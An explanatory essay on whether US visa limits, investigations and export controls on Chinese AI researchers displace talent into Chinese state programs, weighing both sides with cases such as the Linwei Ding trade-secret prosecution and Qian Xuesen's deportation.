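# Do restrictions on foreign AI researchers push talent into state programs?

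## The restrictions, the researchers they reach, and what counts as a state program

Since 2018 the United States has tried to stop researchers from rival countries, above all China, from taking advanced knowledge home. It has refused and revoked visas, investigated scientists over their foreign ties, and applied export controls to people as well as goods. Supporters say these measures slow the spread of militarily useful skills. Critics say they drive able people into the laboratories of the state that Washington wants to hold back. Others think American policy matters less than China's salaries, research money and universities. Much of the dispute is factual and concerns where foreign researchers end up working, and for whom, when a government makes life harder for them.

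The question matters more in AI than in many fields because so much of the skill is tacit, learned by working with others and not written down in papers or code. A paper may describe a model's design, but it seldom records which training runs failed, how the engineers noticed, or what they tried next. Someone who has spent three years on such a team takes that experience to the next job. Chinese-origin researchers, usually defined in data on AI talent as those with a first degree from a university in China, are also a large part of the American AI workforce. The think tank MacroPolo studied papers from a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that these researchers made up more than a third of the top researchers at American institutions. Some of them hold green cards or US citizenship, so the visa rules do not apply to them, but they can still be investigated.

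### Visa limits

The central visa measure is Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed on 29 May 2020. It rests on sections 212(f) and 215(a) of the Immigration and Nationality Act, which let a president suspend the entry of foreigners whose arrival he judges harmful to the country. The Supreme Court read that power broadly in its 2018 travel-ban decision (Thomas 2020, *Trump Clamps Down on Chinese Grad Students and Researchers*). The proclamation bars Chinese nationals from entering on F visas (for students) or J visas (for exchange visitors, including many postdocs) for graduate study or research if they have ever studied at, worked for, done research at or taken money from an entity that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology and people between civilian and military research. The stated reason for the ban is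 that Chinese authorities use some students, mostly postgraduates and postdocs, as "non-traditional collectors of intellectual property".

The ban does not cover undergraduates, permanent residents, people in fields with no bearing on military-civil fusion, or students already in the country. But the University of Massachusetts (2020) told its campuses that the State Department may revoke the visas of students already in the country if it later finds a link to military-civil fusion, and that those who leave may face the ban when they return. A doctoral student whose first degree creates such a link can therefore stay lawfully for years but have good reason to avoid visiting home.

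The number of people the proclamation affects depends on terms it leaves undefined. It lists no institutions or fields, and the State Department publishes no list of its own. CSET, a security and technology research center at Georgetown University, estimated the number by assuming that officials would refuse graduates of eleven civilian universities on the Commerce Department's Entity List, a register of organizations to which American exporters may not ship controlled technology without a license. The eleven include the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities with close ties to the Chinese military. CSET also assumed that every field of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) would count as relevant. Under these assumptions, the ban would stop 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, or 16 to 27 percent of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who start American graduate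 programs in STEM each year. CSET called this a low-confidence estimate. It uses enrollment data from 2017 to 2019 and leaves out researchers on J visas because there were too few data on them.

Five years later the State Department announced a much wider measure. On 28 May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in "critical fields", and would scrutinize all future applications from China and Hong Kong more closely. The National Law Review reprinted the statement in *State Department Issues ‘Put America First, Not China’ Visa Statement* (2025). About 277,000 Chinese students were then in the country. Ambrose (2025), in *US to ‘Aggressively Revoke’ Visas Held by Chinese Students*, reported that the department's spokesperson would not give examples of critical fields.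 The University of Rochester told students in its guidance, *Current and Incoming Students from China*, that the department had published no revocation process, timeline or criteria. By August 2025 Trump was saying he would let in 600,000 Chinese students.

The lasting change was in vetting. *中国学生留美困局* (2026), an article on Phoenix Television's Chinese news site, 凤凰网, about the difficulties of Chinese students bound for America, describes the changes. The State Department paused new student visa interviews in May 2025. When it resumed them on 18 June, it added a review of every applicant's online presence and required applicants to make their social media accounts public. On 15 December it extended the review to H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled foreigners. Some cases also go to Washington for a security opinion from several agencies, and nobody can tell the applicant how long that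 will take. One new PhD in structural biology had been offered a three-year postdoc in Michigan. After her interview in Shanghai on 3 June 2026, officials asked her for five more documents, and in August she was still waiting.

The $100,000 H-1B fee has a different purpose. Trump imposed it on 19 September 2025 through Proclamation 10973, under the same two sections of immigration law. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that the administration presented it as protection for American workers against abuse of the program. It does not single out China. According to IANS's *Second US judge blocks $100,000 H-1B fee* (2026), people born in India accounted for 71 percent of approved petitions in fiscal 2024 and people born in China for about 12 percent. The fee applied to new petitions for workers outside the United States, so it covered a company recruiting in Beijing but generally not a graduate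 already in the country who switched from a student visa. It is therefore poorly targeted as a research security measure, though it can still affect where researchers go.

The United States has also adopted two narrower measures. In 2024 Congress restricted Chinese citizens from working at the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia national laboratories without a waiver, as Ambrose reported. In July 2026 the government limited student visas to four years. Chen (2026) said in *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules* that the change had heightened concern among Chinese students. American doctorates in computer science commonly take five years or more, so the limit would require many students to apply for an extension before they finished.

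### Investigations and export controls

The Justice Department opened its China Initiative in November 2018, telling prosecutors and the FBI to use existing laws and give priority to trade-secret theft, economic espionage and the recruitment of researchers in American laboratories. In most of the cases against academics, prosecutors accused professors of hiding Chinese grants, posts or income from federal agencies. The cases often arose from a professor's membership in a talent program, a government scheme that pays researchers abroad to move to the sponsoring country or work there part-time. In the best-known case, which Thomas describes, agents arrested the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber in January 2020 for concealing payments from China's Thousand Talents program of $1.5 million plus $50,000 a month. Most of the academic defendants were of Chinese descent, though Lieber is not. The department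 closed the initiative in February 2022, after several of the academic cases had collapsed.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, ran a parallel effort that reached more scientists and drew less notice. In August 2018 its director wrote to thousands of grantee institutions, warning them about undisclosed foreign support. NIH staff then sent universities letters asking about more than 200 scientists, most of them of Asian descent. These were administrative inquiries under the terms of NIH grants, without a judge or criminal charges. Because the agency could suspend or withhold funding, universities had a strong reason to take their own action against the scientists. An inquiry could end a career without leaving any public record. Colleagues who heard of one might give up lawful collaborations for fear of being next, a response known as the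 chilling effect.

The deemed-export rule in U.S. export controls treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, which may need a license. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department has also required American citizens and permanent residents to get a license before supporting advanced chipmaking in China.

### What is in force in late 2026

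Proclamation 10043 has no end date and runs until a president terminates it, as the immigration law firm BAL noted in *United States Proclamation issued to restrict entry of certain Chinese nationals* (2020). The public record shows no repeal. The online vetting of applicants and the deemed-export rule both continue. The China Initiative has ended, but prosecutors can still use the statutes behind it, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars members of "malign" foreign talent programs from federal research awards.

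Courts have put the four-year limit on student stays and the H-1B fee on hold. A federal judge suspended the limit on 14 September 2026, according to the University at Buffalo's *Fixed Admission Rule Temporary Pause*. Twenty states won the first ruling against the fee on 8 June, from a federal judge in Massachusetts (Sorokin, 2026, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*), and an appeals court declined in July to suspend that ruling. Trump then extended the fee to 21 September 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026). On 30 September a California judge barred the immigration agencies from enforcing the original fee or its extension, because the agencies had skipped the public comment that federal law requires.

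The fee could return because the Massachusetts judgment set aside the agencies' policy but left the proclamation standing, as the law firm Klasko points out. Another district court upheld the fee, and the law firm Littler notes that an appeal in that case is before the D.C. Circuit. The Department of Homeland Security has also proposed a fee of $103,265 through ordinary rulemaking, with comments due by 24 September, according to the Bureaucracy Times blog post *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026). An employer considering a candidate in China owes nothing extra under the autumn rulings but cannot count on that for the following year.

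### What counts as a state program

Whether restrictions push talent into state programs depends heavily on how "state program" is defined. Broadly defined, a state program is research that a government directs or mainly pays for. In China, this includes both weapons laboratories and statistics departments, so it helps to grade employers by how closely the state controls the work.

| Employer | Who sets the research agenda | Examples in China |
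|---|---|---|
| Military institute | The armed forces | National University of Defense Technology |
| State laboratory | A ministry, a state academy or a local government | Institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences; Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Public university | Largely the professors, on government money | Tsinghua University; Peking University; the Seven Sons, which do far more defense work |
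| Private firm (counted separately) | Owners and managers | Alibaba; ByteDance; DeepSeek |

The number of researchers who enter state programs depends on how "state program" is defined. Suppose ten AI researchers leave American jobs for China, where six join private firms, three join public universities and one joins a state laboratory. Four have entered a state program if public universities count, one if only state laboratories count, and none if only military institutes count. Counting public universities would also put a professor at the University of California in an American state program, which is not what most people in this debate mean by the term.

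Military-civil fusion makes each of these distinctions less reliable. The immigration firm Law and Border describes it as a strategy that coordinates private companies, state-owned enterprises, research institutes, universities and military organizations, and that Xi Jinping placed under a commission he chairs. A researcher at a private firm may therefore do work that reaches the military. But a national policy of sharing is weak evidence about any one laboratory, and treating every Chinese employer as military assumes what the argument is supposed to prove.

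### Transfer prevented, displacement and the four paths

The debate is about two quantities, and one restriction can produce both. Transfer prevented is knowledge or skill that would have reached a rival state without the restriction. Displacement occurs when a restriction leads a researcher who would have worked in the restricting country to go to another country or employer instead.

About 80 percent of the Chinese students who earned American STEM doctorates were still in the United States ten years later, according to a 2021 National Science Foundation study that Ambrose cites. If a visa rule turned away 100 applicants who would have followed that pattern, it would prevent about 20 from eventually taking American training abroad, most of them presumably to China, and would displace about 80 who would have worked in the United States. By headcount, this strongly supports the critics. But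 the 80 percent figure covers all Chinese STEM doctorates, and graduates of the defense universities that Proclamation 10043 targets may go home more often. One returnee at a missile institute could also matter more than dozens of lost employees in web search. And people who stay can pass on knowledge through part-time posts of the kind Lieber held.

A researcher who meets a restriction may stay in the host country, perhaps with fewer Chinese co-authors or a safer topic. Another option is to go home and become a returnee. The Straits Times report *Trump’s H-1B crackdown is starting to drive tech talent back to India* (2026) quotes Chinese education ministry data showing that 536,000 students returned in 2025 after graduating, 8.3 percent more than the year before. That total is poor evidence of displacement because it covers graduates of every subject and does not separate those coming from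 the United States. A researcher may instead settle in a third country such as Canada or Singapore, in which case the United States loses a researcher without China gaining one.

The last path, never leaving home, is the hardest to observe. A student in Wuhan who reads about the visa rules and applies only to Chinese doctoral programs is not included in any count of departures. Proclamation 10043 mostly affects people at this stage, before they start a career abroad, while the investigations affected established scientists already in American laboratories, so studies of one group are little help in understanding the other.

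### How researchers try to isolate the effect

Chinese researchers were already returning before 2018, so a rise in departures after a new rule proves little by itself. Many studies therefore use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period. Suppose 10 in every 100 Chinese scientists leave the United States each year before a rule aimed at them, and 18 do afterwards. Among other foreign scientists in the same departments, the figure rises from 8 to 11. That 3-point rise represents whatever was pushing everyone out, such as a poor job market. Subtracting it from the Chinese scientists' 8-point rise leaves 5 points as the estimated effect of the rule.

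The estimate holds only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. If China doubled its salaries for returning scientists in the same year, the Chinese group would have diverged from the other group anyway, and the method would wrongly attribute the effect of those salaries to the American rule. The third camp can raise this objection against much of the evidence for displacement. Conversely, the estimate would be too small if the rule also frightened the other foreign scientists, because their 3-point change would then include some of its effect.

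Most of the evidence concerns China, and much of it comes from sciences other than AI. The NIH inquiries involved biologists and medical researchers, who depend on federal grants and expensive laboratories and have few employers to choose from. A leading AI researcher can often leave a university for a company that pays several times as much, and no longer need federal grants. Findings from the life sciences may therefore overstate how readily investigations drive AI researchers abroad, although visa rules can affect AI researchers at both universities and companies.

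## The case that restrictions slow the transfer of capabilities

Supporters of the restrictions argue that researchers take frontier skills with them when they move, and that China's government deliberately recruits them. Some of its talent programs have signed researchers to contracts that conflict with the rules of their American employers and funders. Military-civil fusion then lets the army draw on what these researchers know, even when they work for a civilian laboratory. Supporters conclude that limiting access to American laboratories should delay China's military progress even if it cannot stop it.

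The Justice Department and the FBI have made this case mainly by pointing to theft. John Demers, who headed the department's National Security Division when it opened the China Initiative, described China's method as "rob, replicate and replace," meaning that it steals an American company's technology, copies it, and takes over the company's market. In January 2022 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said the bureau was opening a new case against Chinese intelligence operations about every twelve hours. The number of cases depends partly on how hard investigators look, so it will be higher when the bureau gives China priority.

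The House Select Committee on China, set up in 2023, goes further and objects to much lawful study and collaboration. In March 2025 its chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote to six universities, including Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and called the student visa system "a Trojan horse for Beijing". He asked where their Chinese students had studied before, what they were researching and who paid for it.

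### Skill that travels with people

Some of the best evidence that passing on technical skill requires personal contact comes from a study of laser building. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins visited British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser whose design was already public. He found nobody who had built one from written sources alone (*The TEA Set*, 1974). The teams that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had a working laser. Supporters of restrictions think the same is true of training large AI models, and that a Chinese laboratory with no one from an American team must therefore repeat that team's mistakes.

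The clearest cases of deliberate collection involve the Chinese military's own staff. Alex Joske of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a security think tank, found in *Picking Flowers, Making Honey* (2018) that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had sponsored more than 2,500 of its scientists and engineers to study abroad since 2007. Some hid their military employer by giving the name of a civilian-sounding institute. There was little doubt that these people would take their skills back to the army, which had employed them before they left and expected them to return.

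In *From Ph.D. to PLA* (2025), the Select Committee argues more broadly that visa policy lets graduates of universities tied to China's defense industry train in American doctoral programs, and it wants tighter screening. But an undergraduate degree from Beihang University, one of the Seven Sons, does not bind anyone to the army as a military post does. The committee's argument also depends on these graduates returning to China and entering defense work, which enrollment records cannot establish.

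AI capabilities also reach China without anyone moving. Chinese engineers can read published papers and download open models. According to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, the White House has accused China of industrial-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Visa rules do not prevent any of this. But distillation copies a model's behavior without teaching a team how to keep thousands of chips working together on one training run, and experienced people probably matter more for that.

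### Talent-program contracts

China recruits on a large scale and mostly in the open. In *Hunting the Phoenix* (2020), Joske counted about 600 recruitment stations abroad, which overseas associations and individuals ran under contract. He estimated that Chinese programs recruited almost 60,000 professionals from abroad between 2008 and 2016.

Many governments recruit scientists, but American officials objected above all to the contracts China used. The most detailed public account of these contracts is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Securing the U.S. Research Enterprise from China's Talent Recruitment Plans* (2019), a hearing record with a staff report attached. The Thousand Talents program offered members salaries, research money and laboratory space. In return, some contracts gave the Chinese institution rights to the member's inventions. Some required members to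 keep the agreement secret or to get the Chinese side's permission to end it. The staff also warned of "shadow labs" in China where members duplicated their American research.

Such terms can conflict with American rules. Suppose a professor's university owns the inventions he makes with federal grant money, and he signs a contract giving a Chinese university the rights to his inventions on the same subject in the same years. Both universities may then claim the same invention. When he next applies for a grant, he has to list his other posts and funding. He must either break the Chinese contract's secrecy clause by disclosing the post or deceive the agency by leaving it out.

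The staff report also gives examples of outright taking, including a program member who removed about 30,000 electronic files from an Energy Department national laboratory before leaving for China. The senators' staff also blamed American agencies for responding slowly to programs that China had advertised for years. John Brown, an FBI official, told the hearing that the bureau wished it had acted faster.

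These contracts are weaker evidence about the typical member, because the investigators worked from documents that federal agencies had noticed, often because someone was already under suspicion, rather than from a random sample. Agencies can also address secrecy and double commitments without keeping people out, by requiring researchers to disclose foreign posts and refusing grants to those who sign abusive terms, as the CHIPS and Science Act now provides.

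Heavy recruiting does not guarantee good recruits either. David Zweig and Huiyao Wang argued in *Can China Bring Back the Best?* (2013) that the Communist Party had struggled to get the very best scientists to return full time. This does little to reassure supporters of restrictions, because a part-time recruit keeps his access to an American laboratory while he works for a Chinese one.

### Civilian research and the Chinese army

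*Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a CSET report by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, examined the PLA's purchases of AI equipment during 2020 and found that most suppliers were private technology companies, not the large state-owned defense manufacturers. A returnee at a start-up could therefore help the PLA without joining a military institute.

For *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), the Select Committee looked for similar links in research funded by American taxpayers. Its staff found about 1,400 papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 that had both Pentagon funding and Chinese collaborators, and tied more than 800 of them to institutions in China's defense research and industrial base. In one case, researchers at Arizona State University and the University of Texas worked with colleagues at Beihang and Shanghai Jiao Tong University on decision-making under uncertainty. The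 committee thought the work had direct uses in electronic warfare. Moolenaar has proposed barring defense money from projects with Chinese institutions that the U.S. government considers a security risk.

These figures show that researchers were in contact, but not that they transferred capabilities. Anyone can read a published paper, so its results would have reached Beijing without a Chinese co-author. The committee should worry about whatever the co-authors taught one another outside the paper, which a count of papers cannot measure.

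In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai describe fusion as an ambition that Chinese officials are still trying to realize against bureaucratic barriers, and warn against treating it as a finished system. If they are right, only a small part of what returning researchers know may reach weapons programs, and a rule that excludes whole universities would turn away many people for each one whose knowledge would have reached those programs. Supporters of restrictions can point to the scientists who left Los Alamos for Chinese institutes that do military research, but Los Alamos is a weapons laboratory, and most AI researchers have not worked at one.

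### The Linwei Ding case

The most prominent AI theft case concerns Linwei Ding, a Chinese national whom Google hired as a software engineer in 2019 to work on its supercomputing data centers. From May 2022 to April 2023, he copied text from internal documents into the notes app on his work laptop, then converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The government says he moved 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

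Prosecutors said 105 of these documents were trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm (3)* (2026). They covered Google's custom AI chips (Tensor Processing Units), its systems built on graphics processors, the network cards that link the machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips run as one supercomputer.

Ding was looking for work in China at the same time. A Chinese company, Rongshu, offered to make him chief technology officer, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). By early 2023 he was setting up his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, and that only ten people in the world could do so. MiraclePlus, a Chinese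 start-up program, gave Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake.

The former Google engineer's link to a talent program came late. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* describes his late 2023 application to a government-sponsored talent plan in Shanghai, in which he wrote that he would help China reach computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". Prosecutors also said he meant to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government by assisting with an AI supercomputer and collaborating on custom chips.

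By then he was hiding his absences from Google. Prosecutors said he had a former intern swipe his badge at the office while he was in China. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. Google locked him out of its network once it learned that he had presented his company to investors in China.

A grand jury indicted Ding for theft of trade secrets in March 2024, and prosecutors added economic espionage charges in February 2025. Economic espionage, unlike theft of trade secrets, requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Ding argued before trial that the espionage charge could not apply because no government had sponsored the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed because the statute does not require sponsorship, Courthouse News reported. On 29 January 2026, a San Francisco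 jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts, seven for each offense. The FBI called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

On 20 August Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). His main doubt, which he had explained at an earlier hearing, was whether the evidence showed Ding's intent at the time of the theft. Prosecutors had told the jury that the theft ran from May 2022 to April 2023, but their evidence that Ding wanted to work with state-controlled bodies dated from September and October 2023. Chhabria did not think a reasonable juror could infer the earlier intent from the later evidence. He upheld the theft convictions, though he considered the theft "ad hoc,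 disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

On 1 September, a judge sentenced former Google engineer Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The Justice Department is appealing to reinstate the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

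The government has since acted against his backers. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry replied that its AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

Ding's sentence was shorter than the 18 months given to Anthony Levandowski, an American engineer who left Google for Uber (Rosenblatt, 2020, *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google*). Trump pardoned Levandowski the following January. Supporters of restrictions have a stronger example involving defense technology in Chenguang Gong, a dual American and Chinese citizen who transferred more than 3,600 files from a research company near Los Angeles. He received a 46-month sentence, and the U.S. Department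 of Justice described the stolen technology as equipment for detecting nuclear missile launches and tracking hypersonic missiles. But no visa rule could have kept Gong out, because he was an American citizen.

The theft convictions establish that Ding, an engineer, was able to copy confidential plans for a leading AI supercomputer for about a year while preparing to compete with his employer. This is a good reason to monitor copying and to check for undeclared outside businesses. It is less clear that China gained anything. Ding's lawyers said he never used, transferred or sold the files. Prosecutors told the jury that he stole because his own knowledge and experience could not get him what he wanted. If so, the danger came mostly from the documents, whereas the argument for restricting people depends on their own skill.

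Ding's case is not evidence about lawful researchers who take home only what they have learned. Proclamation 10043 would not have stopped him, since Google hired him a year before Trump signed it. A single case also can't show how common theft is among Chinese-origin researchers as a group.

### The reply to the charge of backfire

Supporters can accept that restrictions will drive some able people to China, as critics say, and still defend the policy. They think a few people hold the most sensitive knowledge, so the number who leave is a poor measure of how much capability is transferred.

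Suppose a rule stops two researchers from each taking home knowledge that would have saved a Chinese laboratory a year. It also drives 30 others to China, where each speeds up the work by two weeks. If these effects are independent and can simply be added, the rule denies China 24 months of progress and gives it about 14. Supporters would then be right that the rule slows China overall, even though it drives away 15 people for every one it usefully stops. If each of the 30 instead speeds up the work by a month, China gains 30 months and loses 24, and critics would be right that the rule helps China.

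Nobody has measured these quantities for AI. The reply is most convincing for narrow rules, because a broad rule drives out more of the ordinary researchers without necessarily catching more of the important ones. The reply also assumes that officials can identify the important ones. Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the files he copied. When a company shares its secrets that widely, limiting access to the documents would protect them better than any rule about who may enter the country.

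Supporters add that a delay is useful even if China eventually catches up, because a year's lead in a military technology gives the United States time to build defenses against it. Studies of severed collaborations have found some losses to Chinese research. But the lead also depends on how fast American laboratories move. If a restriction slows China by six months but deprives American laboratories of enough good researchers to slow them by eight, the lead shrinks by two months.

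Several prosecutions of academics collapsed, but supporters think most of the benefit comes from deterrence, which conviction counts don't measure. A scientist who reads about an arrest may decide against copying files or signing a secret contract. This is plausible, but prosecutions may also discourage legitimate collaboration, which doesn't appear in court records either. A fall in joint work after an investigation could reflect both deterrence and this chilling effect.

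## The case that restrictions send talent to the rival state

Critics believe the restrictions frighten many more honest scientists than spies, and that China ends up employing some of those who leave. Yu Xie, a Princeton sociologist, said in 2025 that Chinese universities saw the changes in American policy as "a gift from Trump" that would help them recruit more and better researchers (McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong, *In the race to attract the world’s smartest minds, China is gaining*, CNN). Kai Li, a Princeton computer scientist, said that "losing talent to other countries is actually causing national security issues" (*Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome*, Physics World).

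Li helped found the Asian American Scholar Forum (AASF), which began in early 2021 in response to the case of Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT. Federal agents had arrested Chen that January. His laboratory closed and his research group dispersed, and a year later prosecutors dropped all the charges. When members of Congress tried to revive the China Initiative in 2025, more than 1,000 academics endorsed a letter against it. They said the initiative had served China's recruiters "better than any 'talent program' they ever implemented". Steven Kivelson, a Stanford physicist who helped send the letter, said such policies could harm national security more than the theft they might prevent, according to AASF's *AASF Stands with Over 1000 University Faculty & 6 Nobel Laureates Cautioning* (2025). He did not quantify either harm.

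### What the United States stands to lose

Denis Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, gives the fullest account of how the United States gains from foreign researchers. Simon, who helped run Duke University's campus in Kunshan, wrote it for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors diplomacy and military restraint. He describes a "capture effect" in which American universities attract able students, who work in laboratories while they train. Many then stay through their most productive years, producing American papers, patents and companies. Those who go home have already done several years of research in the United States. China also paid for much of the students' education, since most arrived with a Chinese first degree.

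Simon accepts that limiting access may weaken China, but thinks it weakens the United States more, because American research depends on foreign graduate students. By his estimate, Chinese students make up about 30 percent of graduate enrollment in engineering and computer science. Replacing them would take large new investments, which he sees little sign of. He also expects restrictions to push China into training more of its own scientists, in a more closed system that is harder for Americans to observe. This could happen even if no researcher already in the United States left.

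His claim that the United States has gained more than China from these exchanges is a judgment. He lists fifteen American benefits, from teaching assistants to start-ups, but does not measure China's gains on the same scale.

### How suspicion could lead to a job in China

The career of Lu Wuyuan shows how the critics think displacement happens. Lu, a protein chemist, worked for two decades at the University of Maryland, where he says people long regarded his Chinese affiliations as good for the university's reputation. Then the NIH began an inquiry into them. Lu maintains that his work in China did not conflict with his federal funding, but he retired from Maryland and joined Fudan University, a public university in Shanghai, in 2020. The general argument has five steps:

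1. Suspicion raises the cost of staying.
2. Scientists cut back on lawful collaborations and grant applications.
3. Those with good offers elsewhere leave.
4. Their home government is ready to fund them.
5. The rival state gains people trained at the host country's expense.

Each step is an empirical claim, and evidence for one does little to establish the next. For example, an investigation might frighten 700 of 1,000 scientists but cause only 50 to leave. If 30 of those 50 went to China and five of the 30 joined state laboratories, the investigation would have frightened 140 scientists for each one it sent to a state laboratory.

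There is good evidence that scientists of Chinese origin in the United States are afraid, but government policy is only one of the causes. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 of these scientists at American universities and found that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers. They warned that their sample probably exaggerated the China Initiative's effect. Respondents cited anti-Asian hate and violence almost as often as government investigations as reasons for feeling unsafe.

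Some of the suspicion had a basis. Michael Lauer, an NIH official, said the agency had found a researcher with an undisclosed $5 million start-up package from a Chinese university (Yaffe, 2019, *Academic Anxiety*). But others withdrew from lawful work though no one had accused them of anything. Li decided not to apply with an American-born colleague for a National Science Foundation grant. Yiguang Ju, a Princeton engineer and American citizen, turned down a seat on an Air Force advisory board because he feared it might bring him trouble.

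Neither decision sent anyone to China. A scientist can give up federal money and stay in the United States, which hurts American research somewhat but adds nothing to a Chinese laboratory.

The evidence that restrictions make people leave is harder to interpret. The Asian American Scholar Forum's *Statement for Congressional Roundtable* (2021) describes two prominent scientists whom Chinese universities had tried to recruit for years without success. Both had recently accepted jobs there, which the group attributed to the chilling effect. Because the universities had wanted them for years, the universities' interest alone cannot explain why the two moved when they did. But the group did not name the scientists, and the Chinese offers may have improved. The statement also describes a third scientist who had returned from China to the United States and was considering a post in a country other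 than China.

Well-known departures often have several causes. Simon lists 19 scientists who took posts in China in 2024 and 2025, with their old and new jobs but not their reasons for moving. Zhang Yitang, a mathematician on the list, linked his move to worsening relations between the two countries. McCarthy and colleagues reported that Liu Jun, a statistician who left Harvard for Tsinghua, said he had decided to return for family reasons. Another, the engineer Gao Huajian, said he had "long planned to return to China". Only departures like Zhang's support the argument, though he was describing the political climate in general.

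The best-known case in AI is Song-Chun Zhu, who left the University of California, Los Angeles, for Beijing in 2020 and now leads an AI institute at Peking University. According to Xie and colleagues, an article widely shared on Chinese social media thanked Trump and the China Initiative for sending such scientists home. The article shows how some people in China understood Zhu's return, but it is not evidence of his reasons. Xie and colleagues also acknowledge that far fewer scientists return than stay. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) found that American strength in AI has endured and is built on Chinese talent.

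China is willing to pay to recruit researchers from abroad. A recruiter told CNN that the country's Qiming talent program, which recruits mainly for industry, held an extra round in the summer of 2025 only for people working in the United States and Europe. Wuhan University offered to match new professors' national grants up to 3 million yuan, or more than $400,000. Chinese employers are still selective. Yu Hongtao, a dean at Westlake University in Hangzhou, said he would discourage scientists who only wanted to escape the United States.

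Even when a researcher does move to China, the rival state may gain less than critics suppose. Writing for CSET, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2024) point out in *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* that China already benefits from its scientists while they work abroad. Hannas was formerly the CIA's senior expert on open sources about China. During his 40 years abroad, Gao trained more than 20 scientists who became prominent in China, and in his later years he spent over two months a year working there. His move to Tsinghua in 2024 gave China more of his time, but he had already been helping it a great deal. Hannas and his co-authors also cite research in which returnees published less after moving, and they expect knowledge brought from abroad to lose value as it ages. China may still gain a lot from returnees who publish less, since they may spend those years building a laboratory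 and teaching.

### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen, also spelled Tsien Hsue-shen, is the historical case that best fits the argument. He was a rocket engineer whom the United States trained and employed, then detained and deported. He arrived from China on a scholarship in 1935, took a master's degree at MIT, and then studied at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) under the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán. There he joined a group of rocket enthusiasts nicknamed the "Suicide Squad" for their dangerous experiments. He finished his doctorate in 1939 and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which later became part of NASA. In 1945 the Army sent him to Germany with the rank of colonel to question German rocket scientists, including Wernher von Braun. By 1949 he was Caltech's Goddard Professor of Jet Propulsion.

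On 6 June 1950 the Army revoked Qian's security clearance. Marble and Marble (1997), an oral history by a Caltech colleague and his wife, gives the reason as involvement with the Communist Party. Qian had attended Communist gatherings in California, but his real allegiance at the time "remains a mystery", according to the online history *Early Cold War*. Two weeks after losing his clearance, he announced that he would resign. He planned to visit China to settle family matters and later return.

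Customs officers searched his packed belongings after the moving company reported papers marked "Secret" and "Confidential". Immigration agents arrested him that September and held him for two weeks. Officials who examined the papers found nothing classified in them, but the government still did not let him leave the country.

In April 1951 the immigration service ruled that Qian was subject to deportation, but the government barred him from leaving Los Angeles County without permission. Officials suspected him of communism but also feared what he could do for China, and hoped his knowledge would go out of date while they kept him. New rules let the government stop foreigners from leaving if their knowledge might endanger national security, and it used them to hold some 120 Chinese intellectuals, according to Seton Hall University. Qian could teach but had no classified work. He turned to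 the theory of automatic control and published *Engineering Cybernetics* in 1954.

The US government lifted the travel ban in August 1955, during negotiations with Beijing over captured American airmen. Qian sailed with his family the next month. "I do not plan to come back," he said, according to the Nuclear Museum. Dan Kimball, who as a senior Navy official had tried to keep him in the country, called his deportation "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

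In 1956 Qian became the first director of the Fifth Academy, the part of China's Ministry of National Defense responsible for ballistic missiles. He led the development of the Dongfeng missiles, one of which carried a live nuclear warhead in a 1966 test. China launched its first satellite in 1970.

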